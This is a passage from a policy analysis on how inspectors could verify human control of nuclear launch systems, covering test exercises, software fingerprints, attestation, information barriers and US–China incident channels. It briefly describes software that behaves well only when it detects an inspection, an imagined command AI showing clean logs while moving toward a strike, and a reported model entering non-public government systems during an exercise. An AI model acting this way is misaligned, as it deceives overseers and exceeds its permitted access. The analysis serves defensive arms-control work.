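For an inspection, the host would run the same exercise but leave out the human act. Crews would not turn their keys, or nobody would enter the authentication code, and inspectors would see whether an accepted order appeared anyway. The crews would then repeat the run with the human act included. Without this second run, the test would prove little, because a system with its power cut would also fail to launch.

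According to Hayes, Strategic Command's existing tests measure how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The clock starts when the message goes out, and the calculation assumes that somebody issued the order properly. One table in the command's instruction grades the radio links between aircraft and missile sites as fully satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96. Inspectors would instead need to know whether the weapons could ever work without a person, and there is no public record of a foreign team witnessing such a test.

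A Minuteman exercise also begins too far down the chain of command. It could show that a missile crew has to act, but not that a person has to act before the order reaches the crew. To check that, the host would have to include the Pentagon's command centre, or a copy of it, in the exercise.

An automatic system might also respond only to a particular combination of events, as in Blair's account of Perimeter, and an exercise in peaceful conditions might never trigger it. Inspectors could ask the host to simulate those events. But equipment with ten on-off inputs would have 1,024 possible combinations, and a two-day exercise could cover only a few. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the wiring and code, which can rule out many combinations at once.

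Software could also behave well only because it detected an inspection. Help Net Security compares military AI with malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment, and with a "logic bomb" that does nothing until triggered. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays perfect logs of secure authentications while its reasoning moves towards a pre-emptive strike. This is a thought experiment, but it is a good reason not to accept logs as proof. An observer who checks whether a signal reaches the missile does not have to rely on the software's records.

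The host would risk more here than at any earlier stage, because observers could learn how long each step takes, how crews authenticate an order and what they do when equipment fails. The host could reduce this risk by using a training centre with copies of the real equipment. The Air Force accepts tests on equivalent hardware for its own purposes, but unlike the observers, it can confirm that the hardware is equivalent.

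### Sealing what inspectors examined

Any change to the software makes a successful inspection out of date, so Mittelsteadt proposes several ways to keep checking after the inspectors leave.

The simplest method is to keep a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that the parties could also exchange with their declarations. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file. Inspectors could take away the hash of a launch program without any of the program itself, and compare it with a new hash on the next visit.

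Hashing is a standard technique, but its use for inspecting weapons is still a proposal. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged but not that the computer is running it, so inspectors would have to take the hash from the working machine with equipment that both sides trust. The method also suits only software that stays fixed, because a system that kept learning in service would produce a new hash after every change. The Air Force forbids nuclear weapon software from modifying its own instructions, which makes it well suited to hashing.

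Mittelsteadt also suggests a device that would occasionally hash the system's code and broadcast the result to an observer. This could catch changes made between visits, but it would also place a foreign-approved transmitter inside a nuclear command site.

Mittelsteadt also suggests recording the electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off as it runs. A sensor would learn the computer's normal pattern and report any departure from it. DARPA-funded research detected malware this way more than 99 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that the method would detect a change in who or what controls a launch, and Mittelsteadt warns that ageing chips, power lines and radar jamming could alter the pattern. The host would have a stronger objection, which is that the sensor could also be used to eavesdrop, because spies use the same radiation to reconstruct what a computer is doing.

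He also considers scrambling the code so that inspectors could keep a working copy without understanding it. This was the weakest option when he wrote in 2021, because DARPA estimated that the best scrambling techniques would take about a day to break.

### Reporting and rechecking

The final report should record what inspectors examined, which tests they ran and what happened. It should not declare that a country has human control over its nuclear weapons, because no inspection of this kind could establish that. A good model is US and Russian practice, in which the two team leaders signed a factual account of what took place on site, according to a presentation on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website. If one side thought the other had broken the inspection rules, it could add a statement, and the other could add a reply.

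A procedure for explaining unexpected findings would matter because such a finding may not be a violation. For example, inspectors at a missile base might find panels and cables that can issue launch commands without the normal controls, but these might be equipment for simulated launches. The host would need a way to explain this without revealing everything else the equipment does.

The parties would also need a rule for later changes. The Air Force sorts changes by their possible effect on critical signals. A change to the most sensitive software requires a new independent analysis of that software and every component that connects to it, while a change elsewhere may need only selective retesting. A treaty could copy this by requiring notice and a new hash for any change to a declared component, and a new visit if the change affected how an order is formed or accepted.

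This would work well for equipment that rarely changes but would be awkward for urgent security repairs, because the host would have to either tell its rival that a component needed fixing or delay the repair. The parties could allow notice after the repair, but a cheater could then describe a forbidden change as an emergency repair.

### What a clean inspection cannot exclude

The most serious gap is that a country could hide a second command system. It would not appear on the declared list, so even a perfect inspection of the listed systems would miss it.

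The earlier example can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose that before the inspection there is a 10 percent chance that the host is breaking the rule, and that half of all violations would be outside the declared list. When there is a violation, the inspection of 10 components comes back clean in every case where the violation is off the list, and about 56 percent of the time when it is on the list. Together that makes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.78. The chance of a violation after a clean inspection is then

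(0.1 × 0.78)/(0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent.

These inspections have lowered the chance only from 10 percent to 8. Inspecting all 40 components would lower it to about 5. The last column of the table shows the chance if only a tenth of violations would be outside the list.

| Components inspected | Chance of finding a declared violation | Chance of violation after a clean result, if half are undeclared | The same, if a tenth are undeclared |
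|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 76% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 100% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

All these inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of numbers. Once inspectors have examined a fair part of the list, they gain more by making sure the list is complete than by examining more items on it.

Inspectors could look for a secret launch system by starting at the weapons. Such a system has to reach the missiles, and each missile or its launcher has to accept the command. Perimeter's radio orders, for example, would have been useless without receivers at the launchers. If half of a country's silos had an undeclared receiver of this kind, inspectors who checked five silos at random would find at least one receiver about 97 percent of the time. A cheater could avoid detection by having the secret system imitate a genuine order and send it through the declared receivers.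 The host would also have to reveal how its missiles accept commands, which it would guard as closely as anything in the system.

A government could also change the software after an inspection. Mittelsteadt adopts a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who held that verification is good enough if it detects a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That standard works for a missile build-up, which takes months or years, but a government could switch a launch system to automatic during a crisis, and the system could make a fatal mistake the same day. Mittelsteadt adds that even uncertain detection can discourage cheating, though this is more convincing for a plan made in peacetime than for a decision by a leader who expects an attack within hours.

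Finally, an inspection of equipment cannot reveal whether people have orders to follow a machine's advice. An officer might have instructions to turn the key whenever a screen shows a certain code. Because a person would still turn the key, the system would pass every test described here. Inspectors could ask to see written procedures, but the host could keep a second set or give the instruction verbally. At the top of the chain of command, such an instruction may be unnecessary. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options. A leader who picked from such a menu would still meet the inspectors' requirement for a human act.

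## Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors at a command centre would want to know whether a person must act before a valid launch order can exist. A "yes" reveals little, because both governments have already announced that humans keep control. But showing inspectors the proof is dangerous, because the facts that prove the answer are also the ones an attacker would want.

| Fact | What an inspector learns from it | What an attacker learns from it |
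|---|---|---|
| Codes and how equipment checks them | Whether an order needs a secret that only a person holds | How to forge an order or get a real one rejected |
| Link routes | Whether an order can reach the weapons by a path with no person on it | Which links to cut or jam |
| Software flaws | Whether a program can skip the human step | How to break in |
| Fallback procedures | Whether a machine takes over when leaders don't answer | Whom to kill, and how long the forces would wait |

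If an inspection tool reports an answer without showing the evidence behind it, the host must be sure that the tool reveals nothing else. The inspectors must be sure that the answer comes from the real equipment and that the host has not rigged it. A letter from the host's own engineers would protect the host's secrets but give the inspectors neither assurance.

Software flaws pose an extra difficulty because even a one-word test result can do harm by revealing to inspectors that a program can skip the human step. A host would therefore want to run every test privately first and fix any flaws it found.

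### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors enter a secret site to answer an agreed question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The host plans the route, covers or switches off equipment irrelevant to the question, and decides what the inspectors may carry. If the shielding hides something the inspectors need, the host has to find another way to show it.

Norway and Britain have tested ways to protect secrets during inspections of nuclear warhead dismantlement. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes this joint work, which began in 2007 and was the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They invented two countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania, and acted out inspections. In December 2010, Britain played Torland at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The hosts had instructions to put security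 first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans during the visit, and the hosts' vague wording left them unsure what the facility was for. They could not identify routes by which someone might remove material. Because the hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built, the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on it. The hosts' task had been to demonstrate compliance, but the inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy.

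Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on procedures and definitions long before a visit, and that improvised visits are unlikely to be very useful. They also recommend asking why each item is classified. For example, a host could reveal some facts about a site's physical protection and then change its security arrangements to compensate. Similarly, the host could demonstrate a command system's authentication with codes it had already retired, which would be useless to an attacker. A buried cable or a succession plan would be harder to replace after an inspector had seen it.

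Managed access carries over well to rooms, cables and written procedures, but less well to covered objects. Inspectors can seal a container that holds a warhead and check the seal later. A covered cabinet in a command centre, however, might be sending orders while they stand beside it. They would need the right to trace every cable that leaves the cabinet, even if they never saw inside.

### Information barriers and trust in the device

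An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result. The British and Norwegian version checks for weapons-grade plutonium. A detector records gamma rays from the plutonium, and the electronics calculate the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The device compares this ratio with an agreed threshold and displays a pass or a fail. It does not reveal the exact composition, which a state may regard as secret.

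In autumn 2012 the team tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams, with inspectors from the European nuclear body Euratom present. They improved the analysis and tested the device again in 2014 on standard samples. By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team still had to work out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

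Both sides also needed a reason to believe the result. The host fears that the measuring device secretly records what it measures, and the inspectors fear that it always displays a pass. The UK government requires both parties to confirm that such equipment meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only its agreed tasks. To see what would make approval easier, the team wrote the software twice. One version used Ada, which is fairly easy for people to read but must be translated for the machine by another program. The other used assembly code, which is harder to read but needs less translation. The team found that designing the device jointly helps, but that authenticating it and guarding it afterwards are elaborate and slow.

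Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence in one's own ability to detect a change in its behaviour. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts can mistake trust for confidence. Poor relations cause problems too. In a US–British exercise in 2010 and 2011, described by the Federation of American Scientists in *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, there was friction because the monitors did not expect to justify their checks on the equipment, while the hosts expected an equal say in them. A King's College London project with British and Norwegian partners, described in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, concluded that the need to protect secrets probably makes complete confidence impossible, or at best very difficult.

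Engineers could try to build an information barrier for launch orders. The device would feed the launch-order equipment test inputs that lack the human step, check whether an acceptable order came out, and display only yes or no. One reading would prove less than it does for plutonium, whose composition stays the same throughout an inspection, because launch equipment might behave differently in a crisis. The device would also have to plug into the equipment, while a radiation detector can work from outside a closed container. The host country would see that connection as a way for an attacker to get into the system.

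The box also could not identify who had entered an approval code. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurement, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and no instrument can measure whether an officer is free to refuse.

### Comparing objects without measuring the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect without ever making the secret measurement, so that it would not need to be hidden. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

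The method compares a warhead that inspectors accept as genuine with one that the host claims is identical. Neutrons pass through each object into a grid of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly preloads every detector with a count that complements the genuine warhead's pattern. If the genuine warhead would add *r* counts at some point, the host preloads *N* − *r*, and the final count is

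(*N* − *r*) + *r* = *N*.

If *N* is set at 1,000 and the genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons to a detector, the host preloads 700, and the total is 1,000. The total is also 1,000 at every other point, so the inspectors see a flat picture with no trace of the design. A fake that let through 380 neutrons would produce a total of 1,080. Random variation in such a count is about 32 either way, so the excess of 80 would be suspicious at one detector and conclusive at many.

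The host could cheat by preloading a set of detectors to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspectors choose which set goes with which object. A set prepared for the fake then has an even chance of being placed behind the genuine warhead, where the mismatch would show. After five independent rounds, a cheater would have a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

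Laboratory experiments support the idea. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico distinguished different arrangements of metal cubes using detectors that register neutrons as visible bubbles, so nobody had to trust electronics. In 2018 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a related method to tell mock warheads containing uranium from fakes containing lead, with a foil of secret composition scrambling the signal. Neither experiment used a real warhead.

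The comparison shows only that two items match, so someone has to establish that the reference item is genuine. Delegates at a 2011 workshop held by Norway and Britain discussed this as the "initialization problem". For warheads, inspectors might pick the reference item from a deployed missile. There is no equivalent for a launch console, since two identical consoles could both be automated.

Cryptography comes closer to testing the claim inspectors want to check. A host could commit to a program without showing it, then prove mathematically that the program never produces a valid order without an approval code. But the proof would apply only to the program the host committed to, which might not be the one running in the launch centre. It also could not show that a person entered the code, because that is not a mathematical property of the program. There is no public record of anyone applying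 this method to launch software.

### A software fingerprint, one year later

A cryptographic hash, the digital fingerprint that Mittelsteadt proposes for inspections, is much simpler. Suppose inspectors examine the small program that authorises launch orders and are satisfied that it requires a human act. A year later, they could use the hash to check whether the program has changed.

The two sides first agree on a hash function and a reading device. The device copies the program from the working machine. The host then adds a long random number that it keeps secret. Without this number, a rival could guess a short file even though it can't reverse the hash. If a settings file had only 10,000 possible versions, the rival could hash all of them almost instantly and see which one matched.

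After the device has copied the file, the inspectors add their own random number. This guards against a host that has prepared two programs with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one not. Finding such a pair is much easier than matching a fingerprint that already exists. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a hash function that the US standards institute NIST had once approved. For a sound modern function with 64-character fingerprints, finding a pair would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Mittelsteadt considers a break of the best functions extremely unlikely, but points out that functions with NIST's support have had serious flaws before.

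The device combines the file with both numbers to produce a 64-character fingerprint, which the inspectors take home. A year later they repeat the process with the same numbers. If the fingerprint differs, the file has changed, but the inspectors can't tell from the fingerprint whether the change was a security repair or a new automatic launch rule. The table shows what a match implies.

| Claim | Does a match prove it? | What would help |
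|---|---|---|
| The file is the same as a year ago | Yes, if the device read it honestly | A jointly built device |
| The program needs a human act | Only if inspectors established that the first time | Reading the code |
| The program was in place all year | No | Continuous monitoring |
| The machine runs this program and no other | No | Hardware attestation |
| Timers and lists of authorised senders are unchanged | Only if the fingerprint included them | Hashing the settings too |
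| No other machine can issue an order | No | A complete declaration |
| A person who is free to refuse gives the approval | No | Interviews and exercises |

The third row shows a serious gap. A host with a day's notice could restore the approved file before the inspectors arrived, so they would learn almost nothing about the months between two matching fingerprints. Fingerprints are best at detecting permanent changes, including those the host's own contractors made without telling anyone. A government could use them to find such changes in its own systems without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

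### Hardware that reports what it is running

Hardware attestation is meant to show that the program running on a machine matches the approved file. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where later software can't erase them. An inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the stored hashes. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report.

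*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that some of these features are already common in commercial chips, but it also lists severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Neither government would put a chip made by its rival in a launch centre or believe a report signed by one. Checking that a finished chip matches its published design is still an open research problem.

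The host also owns the machine and can work on it for years. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to intercept data between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the kind of keys used to sign attestation reports. A state could do at least as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the standard should therefore be hardware that shows signs of tampering, like nuclear inspectors' seals, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Such hardware would help if inspectors could examine the chip on each visit.

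Attestation would work better for checking launch software than for checking the people who use it. The chip could show that the approval program was running and had received a correct code, but not why an officer had typed the code.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Fingerprints and attestation both depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and meant to withstand quantum computers.

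The recommended remedy, described in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), is a move to new digital signatures and new ways for computers to agree on secret keys. If that move fixes the problem, the weaknesses are probably in the old signatures and key-agreement methods, not in hash functions. NIST's new signature standards also use hash functions internally, so a general break of those functions would be hard to reconcile with the statement. This is an inference, because the statement does not mention hash functions. A simple precaution would be to lodge two fingerprints made with unrelated functions, so that a cheater would have to defeat both with the same file.

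Attestation is more vulnerable because it relies on signatures. A state that worked out a chip's signing key could run any program and sign a report that the approved one was running. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that built-in keys and the signatures on a device's basic software may be difficult to update during its lifetime. This matters for launch equipment, which can stay in service for decades.

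The new standards may not be a permanent fix. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a separate Anthropic finding that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers also judged the attack impractical. A treaty that relied on attestation would need chips whose signature method the parties could replace.

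Encrypted records carry a different risk, which is that someone may later learn to decrypt them. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt when they can. If inspectors took home an encrypted copy of a launch program for safekeeping, a later breakthrough could expose the whole program. The fingerprint in the example is safer to hand over because it has no key to discover.

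### Neutral inspectors and shared equipment

A neutral inspector of the kind Coe and Vaynman suggest would act as a human information barrier. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways for the agency to check weapons material in classified forms. The British and Norwegian exercises showed that people from a non-nuclear state can visit sensitive weapons facilities without compromising the host's security.

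Neutral inspectors can read the standing orders, question officers separately and notice when a crew treats the machine's advice as a command. No device can do this, so inspectors are the best of these tools for checking people. But they remember what they see, and the host can't erase their memories. To keep any one inspector from learning enough to plan an attack, the parties could have one see the communications routes, another the codes and a third the fallback rules. No inspector would then see the whole procedure, so they might miss a violation that is visible only when the parts are seen together.

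The host will want to keep any shared test device that has handled secret data, so the inspectors can't take apart the one used in the test. They can instead dismantle other devices chosen at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors randomly choose five to take home and dismantle, then randomly pick one of the remaining five for the test. If the host rigged one device, it has a one in two chance of escaping examination and then a one in five chance of being used, so the host has a 10 percent chance of success. Rigging more devices would lower that chance. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they took it apart.

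### How ready the tools are

Recent research on AI treaties mostly concerns large data centres, so its judgements about how ready verification methods are need some adapting to apply here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. It predicts that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. He estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to deploy widely.

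*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. The design is still a rough outline. A similar recorder in a launch centre could show whether an order had left without approval, but it would also collect some of the state's most secret messages.

Launch software is easier to check than a data centre in that inspectors could concentrate on a few small, fixed programs. But a forbidden program would be harder to detect because it would need little computing power. Only a handful of people might know about it, and interviews would work only if one of them talked.

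| Tool | What it can check in a launch system | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Rooms, cables, written procedures | Tried in exercises at weapons sites |
| Information barrier | Whether test inputs produce an order | Laboratory device for plutonium; none known for orders |
| Zero-knowledge methods | Stated properties of a program | Experiments on mock objects; untried on launch software |
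| Software fingerprint | Whether a program or setting has changed | Standard technique; untried between rivals' command systems |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a chip is running | Commercially common; weak against a state that owns the machine |
| Neutral inspectors | Equipment, procedures and people | Long practice with civilian nuclear material |
| Shared test equipment | Whatever the parties design it to test | Research devices for warheads |

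*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted computing infrastructure among the things governments would have to start developing early. Governments would also have to start early on launch equipment. As the United States rebuilds its command system, it could require readable approval programs and replaceable signature methods from the start.

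## What can be checked and done without inspection

Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its command system, and most of the tools for such inspections are years from use. For now, each has to judge the other from published documents and its own intelligence. Both could also take useful steps without opening their command centres to inspectors. In September 2026 they agreed to one, a channel for reporting AI incidents.

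### What an outsider can see

Evidence gathered from a distance can sometimes show that a government has broken its promise, but it can hardly ever show that the government is keeping it. Suppose American intelligence intercepted the signals from a Chinese missile exercise and found that the launch order came four seconds after the simulated warning. No leader could have weighed the warning in that time, so either a machine produced the order or somebody approved it in advance. A five-minute gap would be consistent with either a careful human decision or a program set to wait five minutes.

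| Evidence | What it could reveal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Whether a person must act | A statement of policy from 2024 | No known equivalent |
| Budgets | Which command projects receive money | Detailed, except for secret programmes | A yearly total with little breakdown |
| Procurement notices | What a unit wants to buy | Many public contracts | Some notices, none known for a nuclear unit |
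| Doctrine | Who decides, and how quickly | Long published reviews | White papers and a few sentences on command |
| Exercises | Whether crews wait for a person | Press releases on simulated launches | Occasional media accounts |
| Testimony | What commanders want from AI | Regular public hearings | No equivalent |
| Technical papers | What researchers are able to build | Many | Many, and often the best public source |
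| National technical means | Alert levels, warhead movements, timing | Land-based missiles always ready, so little movement to watch | Most warheads in storage, so loading may be visible |

The main American law is section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. It declares that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards and names three: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the "positive human actions" that carry out a president's decision. The second safeguard would apply to software that accepted a forged launch order. None covers the warnings or advice a president receives before deciding.

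Members of Congress can quote a statement of policy when they ask a commander which systems comply, even though the statement carries no penalties. A ban on funding, like the one some members proposed in 2023, would produce better evidence because auditors could trace the spending.

Public testimony has already shown that US Strategic Command's use of AI has grown, while the American promise of human control has stayed almost the same. In March 2025 the head of the command spoke of a "gap" that it still had to bridge before it adopted AI in the nuclear systems. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast amounts of data (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll's statement doesn't establish that AI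 is used in the warning system or the chain of orders, because Strategic Command does much besides preparing launches.

Satellites and intercepted signals reveal more about how ready weapons are than about who controls them. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. He counts fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China, including empty silos. He argues that states could check a freeze with their own remote intelligence.

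China stores most of its warheads away from their launchers, which is better assurance of human control than the Lima statement. American intelligence can partly check this by watching storage sites and roads. The assurance weakens with each silo that China loads, because loading removes a physical barrier that would have stopped a software error, though it doesn't prove that software has gained any authority.

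Because the United States is more open than China, a Chinese analyst can quote American commanders on their plans for AI, while an American analyst has to work from Chinese company brochures and academic papers. If both countries installed the same warning software, China could document a complaint better than the United States could. American officials might respond by saying less, and the public evidence would then get worse on both sides.

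### Reviews that a government carries out on itself

The United States has a procedure like an inspection of its own safeguards. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required an independent "fail-safe" review of nuclear weapons, their command system and the warning system. Its purpose is to find ways an accident, a cyberattack or false information could lead to nuclear use. A panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, completed a similar review in 1992.

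A government's own reviewers can read code and standing orders that no foreign inspector would see. They could find a contractor's change or a staff shortcut that the president never heard about. But a US review would be weak evidence for China, because Beijing would have to trust both the result and the reviewers' independence.

Washington could make its review somewhat more useful by publishing the reviewers' questions without the answers. One might be whether any program can send a launch order after an officer fails to respond. If China then ran its own review with the same questions, neither side would learn the other's results, but each would know that the other's leaders had been told to look into them. Comparing the two lists of questions would also show whether the governments mean the same thing by human control.

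### Shared definitions and published safeguards

About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made more direct proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the dialogue helps to inform official talks, but neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

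Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. They could begin with conditions that depend on equipment, such as the rule that no system may send an order in response to silence. They could agree on that rule without revealing any codes, sensors or routes.

Negotiators could easily agree on a definition of human control and still interpret it differently. To find out, each government could separately write down how the definition applies to a few invented cases, and then the two could exchange answers. One case might be a system that launches after ten minutes unless an officer cancels. If one side answered that a person is in control of that system and the other answered that no one is, they would have found the disagreement before a crisis.

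Governments could also describe their safeguards without negotiating an agreement. The UN resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI will stay under human control and won't initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. Kimball would also have these states submit regular reports to a standing group of government experts, covering the AI tools in their command systems and the steps they have taken to reduce the risks. In the Arms Control Association's magazine in September, he also proposed independent audits.

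Each government would write its own report, so a rival would have good reason to doubt it, but specific statements are harder to fake than general ones. A single leaked manual could disprove the claim that two officers separately confirm every warning, while a claim like "humans remain in control" is too vague for almost any document to disprove. Repeated reports would also make omissions visible. When the United States dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" from its 2026 wording, outsiders noticed because they could compare it with the 2022 text.

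Describing safeguards in detail can also expose weaknesses. The United States already publishes its rule that two different kinds of sensor should support a warning. If China announced that it had the same rule, it would answer one of the main doubts about its warning system, but admitting that it had no such rule would tell an attacker that fooling one sensor might be enough. Governments with good safeguards can therefore describe them without revealing this kind of weakness, while a refusal may mean either that a safeguard is missing or that the government keeps everything secret.

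### A ban on attacks that AI starts

Sisson and Jiang also discuss a danger that the Lima sentence omits, which is that one side's software could attack the other's command network. Sisson argues that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

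Jiang proposes two explicit red lines. AI should not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and it should not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He would add protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

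As AsiaOne describes them, both proposals have a gap: a general could still order an AI-run attack on an enemy's warning satellites. The rule protects leaders from an unintended attack, but a deliberate one could leave them just as unable to detect incoming missiles.

Compliance with this rule is in one respect easier to observe than compliance with the Lima sentence, because the victim may find the intrusion in its own network, without access to the attacker's territory. But the traces would show what the program did, and probably not whether a person had approved it. A ban on all peacetime intrusions into nuclear command networks would be much easier to check, since any intrusion would break it. It would also be harder to agree on, because it would ban a kind of spying that both countries' intelligence agencies presumably value.

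The narrower rule could also backfire. If Beijing had promised that only a human may start such an attack, American officers who found Chinese code in a warning network would have more reason to think someone had ordered it. The promise would give China an incentive to restrain its software, but it would also make a real accident look more deliberate. Governments that adopt the rule therefore also need a quick and believable way to report accidents.

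### How the incident channel is supposed to work

The channel grew out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices in September 2026, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry described an exchange at these talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel.

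Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In a November speech in New York, summarised in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents involving their advanced models and to exchange practices for testing models before release. He also spoke of "keeping human judgement firmly in command of the technology".

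EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round of talks due that month. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thought cooperation might start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

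A recent case shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly that no American official had ordered it. Washington could have sent an alert only if it had known about the incident, so the channel also depends on companies telling their governments promptly.

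Nuclear command may fall outside the channel. Bessent described incidents involving each country's "SI models", which suggests the advanced systems that companies and laboratories build. An old warning program that mistook a satellite launch for an attack might not count as an incident, although it could do far more damage. The two governments could fix this by defining incidents by their possible effect, for instance by including any unexpected software behaviour that might look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

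Jiang had asked for a dedicated military hotline. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they agreed after the September summit to sign "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details.

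Officers and officials from both countries then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to a Pentagon release reported in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later the Russian magazine *Profile* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum. None of these accounts mentions AI as a subject of the military talks.

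The two bureaucracies don't match well either. In China the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington the subject is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, and the Treasury led the September talks. A Chinese official with urgent news about a military program might not know which American office to call.

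### The record of unanswered calls

The main reason to doubt a new hotline is that China has delayed or refused calls from the United States in past crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and for hours Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China turned down a call between the two defence chiefs.

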